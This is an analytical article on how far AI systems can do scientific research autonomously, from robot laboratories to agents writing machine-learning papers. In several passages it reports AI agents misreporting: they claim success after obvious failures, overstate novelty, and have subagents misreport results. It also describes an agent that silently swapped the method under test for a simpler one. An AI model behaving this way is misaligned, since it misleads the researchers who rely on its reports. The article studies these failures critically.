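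The team also reports seven discoveries. Three repeat findings that people had already made but that Kosmos did not look up during the run, such as how cooling changes the metabolism of mouse brains. In another of these three, on solar cells, Kosmos also found that the current fell steadily as solvent vapour rose during manufacture. Nobody had reported this, and the researchers who owned the data later confirmed it. The other four discoveries add something new.

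Collaborating scientists estimated that an average Kosmos run did work that would have taken them about six months. The team calculated about four months, assuming 15 minutes to read each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, or roughly 700 hours in total. But few scientists would read that many papers in full to answer one question, so the calculation measures the amount of work Kosmos did rather than the time it saved.

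The accuracy test also cannot detect omissions. Zhang describes a Stanford molecular geneticist who gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After she corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed. Even if every statement in the first analysis had been accurate, it would have missed this finding. By the walk-away test, the run depended on her after it had started, and on her knowing what the column meant.

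### Who did what

The table divides each project into the six steps of a research programme. It describes the leukaemia study for Co-Scientist, the eye study for Robin and a typical run for Kosmos.

| System | Choosing the question | Defining success and supplying data | Forming a hypothesis | Designing a test | Carrying it out | Interpreting the result and deciding what comes next | King's level |
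|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | People | People set the goal and the list of drugs; AI searched the literature | AI; people chose from its list | People, partly using AI's reasons | People | People | 2 |
| Robin | People named the disease | AI chose what to measure; people produced the data | AI | AI outlined it; people changed and completed it | People | AI analysed and proposed; people wrote the analysis prompts and decided when to stop | 2 |
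| Kosmos | People | People | AI | AI | AI, by running code | AI; people checked the reports | 3, within one dataset |

King's survey classes Co-Scientist and Robin as agentic systems, not AI Scientists. Robin is the harder of the two to grade, but it fits Level 2, which is defined by repeated human intervention. The researchers selected the candidates, replaced the material in the test and told Finch what kind of analysis to do. If they had only followed Robin's instructions, there would be a case for Level 3.

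Kosmos reaches Level 3 only if analysing existing data counts as running an experiment. King's definition of an AI Scientist does allow computational experiments, but Kosmos cannot collect measurements that its dataset lacks. Its account of the cooled mouse brains remained uncertain because the dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present but not how fast the brain was making it. The Stanford run belongs at Level 2 because the geneticist had to correct it.

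### The missing comparison with experts

None of these results shows whether the AI systems' hypotheses are better than those the scientists would have produced themselves. Gottweis and colleagues collected experts' best guesses for 15 research goals and entered them in the tournament, where Co-Scientist's ideas were eventually rated higher. But the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own system, and nobody tested the two sets of ideas in a laboratory. Thakur reports that the liver study tested 25 drugs, only some of which the AI recommended. The others could show how well experts would have done only if they were experts' best guesses for the same purpose.

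The number of drugs is also too small to give a reliable success rate. One of the three novel leukaemia drugs succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. A fair trial would take equal numbers of candidates from the AI, from experts and at random from the same list of drugs, hide where each came from and test them all on the same cells. The random group would show how often drugs slow the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish when nobody has selected them for it. If the AI's candidates succeeded half the time and the experts' a quarter of the time, the trial would need about 60 from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

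Expert judgement is also an inconsistent standard. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed specialists the same pair of Robin's hypotheses more than once, the specialists made the same choice only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The LLM judge was consistent 88 per cent of the time, and on average it shared 7.25 of its top ten hypotheses with the experts. This overlap suggests that the judge imitates the experts' preferences well, but it gives little indication of whether either picks drugs that work.

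The three systems also can't be ranked against each other because their results were measured differently: Co-Scientist's by the doses that slowed cell growth, Robin's by the beads that retinal cells swallowed, and Kosmos's by the statements that a scientist could confirm. Each system's developers helped evaluate it and chose which projects to publish, so the number of goals that produced nothing useful is unknown. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence for a full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal". Each biomedical test is slow and gives only a partial answer, whereas mathematicians can check thousands of an AI system's proposals with little effort.

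The models behind the published results are also old. Co-Scientist's tests used Gemini 2.0, and the Robin preprint used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from around early 2025. Even then, Gottweis and colleagues found that newer reasoning models came close to Co-Scientist's ratings with far less computing. A trial run today should therefore include a current LLM working alone, to measure how much the tournament of agents still adds.

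## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

Co-Scientist and Robin depended on people to do the laboratory work. In a closed-loop laboratory, robots run an experiment, and software analyses the result and chooses the next experiment. King dates the first AI system that directly controlled laboratory equipment to 1990 and credits it to Jan Żytkow and colleagues.

Some of these loops optimise a number. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review, describes how a company's software remotely controlled a government laboratory's screening robot in 2021. The software found the best conditions for an enzyme test after trying only 7 per cent of the possible combinations. It could do this without a model of why those conditions worked.

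Other loops test explicit hypotheses, which are claims about how something works that an experiment could refute. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* describes an early loop of this kind, whose rule was to run the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses. Suppose there are eight hypotheses, each naming a different yeast gene as the source of a missing enzyme. If four of them predict growth on a certain medium, the test eliminates four whether or not the yeast grows, and three such tests could leave a single gene. If only one hypothesis predicts growth, the test will probably eliminate just that one.

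### Adam and Eve

The robot scientist Adam looked for the genes behind orphan enzymes, which carry out reactions thought to occur in yeast but have no identified gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains its method. Adam found genes that make the enzyme in other organisms, then searched for yeast genes with similar sequences and treated each match as a hypothesis about which gene was responsible. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 compounds, to predict which nutrients would change the growth of a strain without that gene. Robots grew the strain and normal yeast with and without those nutrients, and software compared the growth curves.

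Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report in *The Automation of Science* that it confirmed 12 hypotheses for which no earlier evidence existed, using the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The literature already contained strong evidence for another six, but this evidence was missing from Adam's database. These six therefore served as an unplanned test of the method, and Adam's results passed the same threshold for five of them.

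Growth curves are indirect evidence, so the researchers purified the proteins from three of the genes and tested them by hand. All three carried out the predicted reaction, a step in making the amino acid lysine. One of the three was among the six genes already in the literature, so the hand tests directly support only two of the 12 new findings. King, Rowland and colleagues call Adam's knowledge "modest" but not trivial, because the lysine result may solve a 50-year-old puzzle.

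Adam also made a mistake by missing another possible explanation for one of its results. It concluded that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase, and the statistical evidence for this was among the strongest of all 20 results. But the gene makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the growth curves by itself. According to Sparkes and colleagues, Adam could not consider this explanation because its model did not represent that kind of control. The gene may still make glutaminase as well.

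People had set up much of this work. Two Cambridge biologists helped build the metabolic model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions, according to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*. Once in place, the system could repeat its cycle without further intellectual help, although King, Rowland and colleagues advised keeping a technician nearby.

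Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs against neglected tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how people engineered yeast strains for it, replacing an essential yeast enzyme with a parasite's version in some strains and the human version in others. A promising compound slows the growth of the parasite strains but not the human one. Developing each such test took one person about a month and cost roughly $15,000.

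Eve can start by testing a random part of its compound library and rechecking the hits. It then fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and uses the model to choose the next 64 compounds. It favours compounds whose predicted activity is high or uncertain. In a simplified version, Eve adds the uncertainty to the predicted score. A compound predicted to score 70, give or take 5, gets 75, and one predicted to score 60, give or take 20, gets 80. Eve would test the second compound first because the result would provide more information.

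Williams and colleagues call these statistical models hypotheses too. But when a prediction fails, Eve adjusts the weights it gives to parts of a molecule, whereas a failed prediction by Adam counted against a specific claim about which gene does what.

Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound studied as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The parasite's enzyme was 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human one. TNP-470 was already known to act against a related malaria parasite through a different enzyme, so only the second target was new. Eve made this finding by screening a library of about 1,600 approved drugs and rechecking the hits, not through the learning cycle. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review, mentions the result alongside Eve's use of machine learning in place of brute-force screening. The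 case for the learning cycle rests on an economic model, in which choosing compounds with AI outperformed standard screening.

### A-Lab and the meaning of "novel"

A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Its targets came from calculations of which compounds should be stable, including some by Google DeepMind. Language models trained on the literature proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients and then analysed the product by X-ray diffraction. When a recipe failed, software used the result and thermodynamics to propose a better recipe.

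The laboratory described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*. Other publications also cite this result.

Other scientists then questioned whether A-Lab had identified its products correctly and whether they were new. A material's diffraction pattern is a series of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and similar arrangements can produce nearly the same peaks. For example, in a compound containing two metals, the metal atoms may occupy separate fixed positions or share positions at random. If the two metals scatter X-rays about equally, the patterns are hard to tell apart, and a known disordered compound may be mistaken for a new ordered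 one.

In January 2026 Nature published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation". This understates the problem, because the original title itself claimed novelty. The abstract of the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63 per cent.

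*Author correction an autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a summary on the news aggregator Briefly, reports that the researchers reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. It also reports that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. If so, A-Lab still showed that a robot can make most of the compounds on a list without help. But it was much weaker evidence of discovery than the original title implied, and people had to redo the interpretation before others could rely on it.

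### Sixty thousand facts about yeast

The most recent system in this line, from King's group at Chalmers, again studies yeast. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Journal of the Royal Society Interface, 2026), Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues combined Adam's logical approach with LLMs and robots, including Eve's.

The system began with about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as which yeast strains tolerate which chemicals, written in a form that software can reason over. A program searched these facts and found 735 recurring patterns, each expressed as a short logic program. One pattern picks out strains with one deleted gene that are unusually sensitive to lithium. The system then fitted a linear model to an existing dataset of amino-acid levels in 4,678 single-gene deletion strains to find which patterns were associated with high or low levels. This produced 1,933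 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. For example, the lithium pattern was associated with low arginine, which suggested that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium.

The hypotheses therefore came from logic and statistics. The LLM, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, turned them into experiments. One agent wrote an explanation and several plans, a second picked the best plan, and a third converted it into a file that the laboratory software could run. Robots prepared the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth and the chemicals inside the cells. For each amino acid, the system selected the hypothesis with the largest weight in its model. Testing all 1,933 hypotheses one after another, at 20 hours each, would take more than four years.

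The experiments were about interactions. An amino acid may have one effect on healthy yeast and another on yeast under stress from a chemical, and the hypotheses concern the difference. In simplified form, the statistical model was:

log(growth) = *a* + *bS* + *cN* + *dSN*

Here *S* is 1 if the stressful chemical is present and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the amount of amino acid added. The coefficients *b* and *c* are the separate effects, and *d* is the interaction. If *d* is negative, the amino acid makes the stress worse than expected from the separate effects. Each experiment also included a control, usually another amino acid that the model did not link to the stress.

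The first seven experiments used five amino acids: arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline. The last two rows below are a follow-up experiment and a hypothesis that the researchers checked against data they already had.

| Compound added | Stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific to the compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
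| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate (follow-up) | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline (existing data) | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

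The directions for glutamate and formic acid follow the paper's text, because its summary table has them reversed. The prediction failed either way.

The clearest success was the interaction between arginine and caffeine. Each extra millimolar of arginine reduced the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by 19 per cent more than the separate effects predicted. Alanine, the control, also made caffeine more harmful, by 31.6 per cent at 5 millimolar, but arginine's effect at that dose would be about 65 per cent if the 19 per cent compounds with each millimolar. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that arginine and caffeine both act on TORC1, a group of proteins that helps to control growth, but they did not test this.

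Five of the first seven predictions concerned combinations that turned out to have a clear effect, and the system got the direction right for two of those five, about what chance would give. Seven experiments are far too few to measure the system's accuracy, but they provide no evidence that its large weights identify true hypotheses. Its wrong predictions could still be useful. For example, lysine protected yeast against concentrated sucrose, the opposite of what the system had predicted, and the effect was strong and fairly specific.

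For the follow-up, the system fitted a model to the chemical measurements from the formic acid experiment to find which substances went with better growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked substance the researchers had in stock. (Adam's lysine genes process the same compound.) Adding aminoadipate partly rescued yeast from formic acid, by 7 per cent per millimolar.

Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this rescue may be an artefact, because both substances are very toxic on their own. For example, if formic acid alone leaves 10 per cent of normal growth and aminoadipate alone leaves 20 per cent, the statistical model predicts 2 per cent for the combination. If measured growth cannot fall below 5 per cent, the combination will look like a rescue even though neither substance protects the cells.

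The researchers say the system needed no intellectual input beyond a definition of its scope and limits. Those limits were substantial, since people chose the organism, the databases, the form of the hypotheses, the stock of compounds and the statistical tests. People also prepared solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates between machines, carried files between computers that were not networked, and checked every experimental plan for safety.

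### What the press release claims

Chalmers announced the study on 30 September 2026. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) quotes Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, as saying the system could identify promising questions, test them and "iteratively refine its understanding". Two days later, Euronews said in the headline of *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) that the system designs and runs its own experiments.

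The paper supports the release's claim about designing and running experiments, except for the manual work. "Identify questions" is a stretch, because the system tested only whether a given nutrient changes yeast's resistance to a given stress. The refinement was one follow-up experiment. "Validates" is the most misleading word, because most of the predictions failed, which the release does not mention. The evidence for the new interactions also comes from only one laboratory's platform, whereas Adam's researchers used a different method to check some of its conclusions.

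King sensibly cautions in the release that people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the broader significance of results and overseeing ethics. On his own scale, the Chalmers system is at Level 3, like the other closed-loop systems.

| System | What it decided | What people decided | King's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Candidate genes and growth tests | To study orphan enzymes; the metabolic model and the format of experiments | 3 |
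| Eve, screening a library | Which hits to recheck | The disease, the target and the compounds | 1 |
| Eve, learning cycle | Which compounds to test next | The disease, the target and the compounds | 3 |
| A-Lab | Recipes and how to improve them | The list of targets; later, which identifications were sound | 3 |
| Chalmers system | Hypotheses, controls and experimental plans | The form of hypotheses, the facts, the available compounds and safety | 3 |

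The Chalmers system is a borderline case because King's Level 2 includes systems that need people to transfer information or approve steps. But carrying a file between two computers adds no scientific judgement, and neither does a safety check that doesn't change the hypothesis. Both are like replacing a bottle of reagent, so Level 3 is a fair rating.

### From Level 3 to Level 4

According to King, automating longer chains of steps will not be enough to reach higher levels. A system would have to change how it represents a problem, invent new experiments, recognise when an instrument is inadequate, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. All four laboratories show why this is hard.

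At Level 4, a system must form subsidiary questions of its own. To meet this standard after its glutaminase result, Adam would have had to generate the question of whether the gene might affect growth in some other way. It could not do so because its model had no terms for the regulation involved. "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent," King writes. The Chalmers system came closer when its data led it to aminoadipate, which was not among the 16 amino acids in its original hypotheses, though the new question had the same form as the old ones.

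LLMs could help, since ordinary language can express questions that a fixed logical form cannot. The Chalmers LLMs proposed biological mechanisms, but the researchers made little use of these proposals. The LLMs also struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes confusing the direction of an effect. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about what current models would do.

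New kinds of experiment are harder because they may require equipment the laboratory lacks. Adam could only grow yeast and measure it, so people had to decide that purified proteins would be a better test. The Chalmers system measured how much of each chemical a cell contained. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine without building up inside the cells, so a substance that the cells make from glutamate may be responsible. Testing this would require measuring how fast the cells convert one chemical into another. A Level 4 system would need to notice that it needed this measurement and either obtain it or ask for it.

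The Chalmers experiments offer a partial way to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. Each hypothesis is that adding a nutrient raises its level inside the cell and that the higher level changes the cell's resistance. The researchers measured both effects, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Did the level inside the cell rise? | Did resistance change as predicted? | What follows | Example |
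|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The theory gains support | Arginine and caffeine |
| Yes | No | The theory is probably wrong | Arginine and lithium |
| No | Yes | The prediction was right, but perhaps for another reason | Glutamate and spermine |
| No | No | The experiment did not test the theory | Glutamate and formic acid |

A system that followed this table would abandon the lithium hypothesis and look for another way to test the formic acid hypothesis. The Chalmers system recorded the measurements needed to do this, but the researchers drew these distinctions themselves in the paper.

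The table also depends on knowing in advance what could go wrong. Adam's test of the gene *MEU1* found no significant effect, although strong evidence in the literature supported the hypothesis. The growth curves would not have shown that the experiment was at fault. In A-Lab, a target may fail to form because the recipe was bad or because the prediction that it would be stable was wrong, and the diffraction pattern may not be clear enough to show what did form.

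A laboratory could measure how well a system distinguishes a faulty experiment from a false hypothesis by secretly spoiling some of its experiments, for example by leaving the nutrient out of a stock bottle. A system ready for Level 4 would often identify the bottle as a possible cause and repeat the experiment before rejecting the hypothesis.

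## Agents that carry out whole computational studies

Even robot laboratories need people for some of the manual work, but research done entirely on a computer involves no such work. In machine learning, which builds programs that learn from data, an experiment is itself a program, so an agent that can write and run code can attempt every step of a study. If the autonomous-scientist picture is going to come true anywhere soon, it should be here, and most attempts to automate whole studies have been in AI research.

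### From an idea to a reviewed paper

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released a system called the AI Scientist in 2024. The company published results from an improved version in Nature in March 2026, as *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) treats the AI Scientist as one of the systems that established the pattern of software generating ideas, writing and running code, and drafting a full paper.

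The system starts from a broad area of machine learning and prompts an LLM for ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches earlier papers to see whether an idea is new. Suppose one idea is that a neural network learns better if it is trained on easy examples before hard ones. The LLM writes a program that trains one network in this order and another in random order. Other software runs the program and returns the results or error messages to the LLM, which revises the code.

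The 2024 version worked from starter code that people had written. The later version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), does not need starter code. It uses a tree search, in which it writes several versions of the experiment, repairs or drops those that crash, and builds on the most promising ones. For example, if both networks get 99 per cent of the answers right, the task is too easy to reveal a difference, so the next version would use harder data.

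Searching this way increases the risk of a false result. If the order of the examples makes no difference, each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Before writing up its best branch, a system therefore needs to repeat that experiment from new random starting points.

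Finally, the LLM produces figures and text, and an automated reviewer scores the paper. The reviewer is an LLM with a prompt based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automated self-evaluations tend to overrate research compared with human reviewers. It also repeats the developers' advice to treat the AI Scientist's results as hints of ideas worth a follow-up study.

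### Why passing peer review is weak evidence

Sakana's researchers also submitted three of the system's papers for double-blind review by humans at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* One of the three scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

People filtered the work twice before any reviewer saw it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that the researchers picked three promising ideas from 40 the system had generated. They also read many of the finished papers and chose which to submit. The one-in-three success rate therefore reflects the system and its human editors together, and the system alone would probably have done worse.

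Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. These figures are consistent because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and only 12 or 13 of those are accepted by both, they disagree on about 25 of the 100.

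Automated papers cost little to produce, so a developer can benefit from this noise by submitting many of them. If each weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and need not mention the others. Even a careful reviewer may miss serious faults, since NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

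Other acceptances are also hard to interpret. Autoscience Institute's system Carl had three of four papers accepted at a conference, but with varying amounts of human input, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Intology's Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript, review it internally and respond to the conference's reviewers.

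*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports a stronger result in favour of these systems. Ten experts scored 20 papers on detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, without knowing which an AI system had written. They rated the AI papers about as highly as papers from three established conferences. However, sorting images by disease has a ready-made measure of success, so the system did not have to work out what would count as an answer.

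FARS, another fully automated system, gives a better idea of the usual quality because its developers had experts review most of its papers. It produced 166 papers on AI in its first public run, and experts wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of them. *FARS* (2026) reports an average rating of 3.23. Only 16 of the 140 papers (11.4 per cent) reached 6, which on ICLR's scale means just above the acceptance threshold. An automated reviewer gave markedly higher ratings. But in *MLReplicate* (2026), which compared several automated research systems, including the AI Scientist, automated reviewers gave no system an average above 2 out of 4.

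### Four attempts that produced one paper

Trehan and Chopra published a candid record of how such studies go wrong. They built a pipeline of six agents, mostly running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the experiments and write the papers. They started from more than 135 published papers and asked the researchers behind the relevant ones whether the agents' ideas were good and feasible. They then narrowed the ideas down to four, three of which failed.

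One failure was an attempt to combine two published methods so that a program could plan ahead in an unpredictable simulated world. The training run hit its time limits after completing 1 per cent of its steps. Claude Code treated the delay as a fault and rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method, which removed the idea the study was meant to test. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. It is hard to notice because the new code runs and produces results.

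The agents also failed to recognise when their results were meaningless. In one case they kept testing a hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95 per cent below its published level. They reported success after obvious failures and described their work as the first of its kind. Trehan and Chopra suspect this comes from training LLMs to be agreeable, but they did not test the explanation.

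The fourth idea concerned jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The agents tested whether a method for spotting an LLM's invented answers could also detect jailbreaks, and found that it often failed. Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference that required an AI system as lead author, accepted the resulting paper. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.*, a panel of AI reviewers reduced 315 submissions to 80, and human reviewers then helped choose the final 48. The human who reviewed the jailbreak paper called it technically sound but thought it was original mainly in showing the limits of a borrowed method.

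On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra rated the AI's share of the experimental design, execution and writing at 95 per cent or more. But they had noticed degenerate output in the experiment that the agents had missed, and they had edited the paper with Claude Code to tone down its claims. A percentage of the labour, like a count of hours, doesn't show how much this kind of help mattered. If they had not noticed the bad output, the study might have had no valid result to report.

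### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, called a shadow evaluation, that avoids some of these problems. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in an essay that AI might slow science.

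The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how an LLM's personas, the characters it can adopt, are structured and how people can control them. The other was about a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. This could happen to a hospital's model if the patients became much older.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and further credit for GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent could search the web, pass work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers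 were hard to read.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but no agent did. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time, and the researchers found no sign that the main agent had faked a result to get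 a better grade. Trehan and Chopra's agents, which ran on older models, had been much quicker to claim success.

The agents' problems began when their early experiments failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had shown only that six attempts had failed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

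Many of the agents' experiments were also underpowered, meaning too small to reliably detect a real effect. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent, and a researcher tests the old and new versions on 100 different questions each. Chance shifts the difference between the two scores by about 7 points, so the test will usually miss the improvement. The researcher would need roughly 1,500 questions for each version to have a good chance of finding it. An agent that abandons an idea after the small test has learned very little about whether it works. These agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so they abandoned their best ones first.

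Criticism from the agents' own reviewer didn't help. Over about 15 rounds, the reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged". Neither agent started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

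This evidence comes from only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they have released the reviews so that others can check their judgement. The low grades are easier to trust because the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the papers. But neither paper was good, so it is unclear whether that reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

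The evaluation was also easier for the agents in one respect, because people supplied the question. Both agents were therefore working at Level 3 on King's scale. They had a great deal of freedom but little success. Kapoor told Nature that the team had not tested research taste, the ability to decide which question to study.

### Whether a better scaffold would have helped

Cong Lu, who co-created the AI Scientist and now works at the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, thinks the agents had too few guardrails. In *AI isn't ready to research itself*, a Nature news story from August 2026, he says a more restrictive scaffold, like the AI Scientist's, would easily have solved some of the problems. Kapoor replied that his team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and was still improving the scaffold and testing better models.

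Lu is probably right about some of the failures. Software can enforce a page limit or refuse to let an agent stop early. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar method when they repeated the detector study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop sent it a fresh review and restarted it. The agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no novel contribution.

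This was one run, and the team spent less time tuning the scaffold for it. It shows that the first result was not simply due to OpenClaw, but another scaffold might still work. The researchers had also tried barring the agents from starting to write for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed to an approach early. When the team asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using logs of earlier failures, it made sweeping changes based on single cases.

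If a system succeeded with a better scaffold, the evidence for its autonomy would depend on what people had built into the scaffold. A rule that made an agent start again after three rejections would be useful on any question, so a system that succeeded under it would still deserve its autonomy level. A scaffold that specified which datasets make a convincing test would weaken that claim, because people would have defined success. The second kind of help looks more relevant to the detector study, where the agent could already start subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches but rarely used them to begin again.

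### A society of 936 agents

Agents might also catch one another's mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that scientists share partial results and learn from one another's failures, while most research agents work in isolation. They built EinsteinArena, a platform where agents work together on open problems.

A much broader test ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarises its results in detail. People in 35 laboratories set up 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about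 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models.

People chose the broad themes and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, and each agent typically led one study from the literature review to publication, according to Times Higher Education. This comes closer to King's Level 4 than anything in the robot laboratories, because the agents formed their own narrower questions within a theme. But the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody has fully verified their reports, according to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*. People also had to review the finished studies to decide which results deserved attention, so the agents remain at L2 on the scale in *AutoResearch AI*.

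Some of the agents' habits were better than those of many human scientists. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6 per cent of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit.

The agents reviewed one another's work much less reliably when they read only the text. One laboratory founded a journal in the last week, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than 4 cents each. Referees who read only the manuscripts caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objections therefore gave an editor almost no information about whether a draft was flawed.

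Running the code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies. These tests overturned the study's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. These rates do not apply to all 936 studies, because the editor tested only points that a referee had already criticised. Reading alone could not settle which major criticisms would overturn a conclusion. In one study, an agent found leaked benchmark answers in its own data and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent to 64.6 per cent.

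Interpretation was the weakest part, as it was for Kosmos. Of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that no effect existed. The detector agent made the same mistake on a much smaller scale.

### Ahead on rigour, behind on ideas

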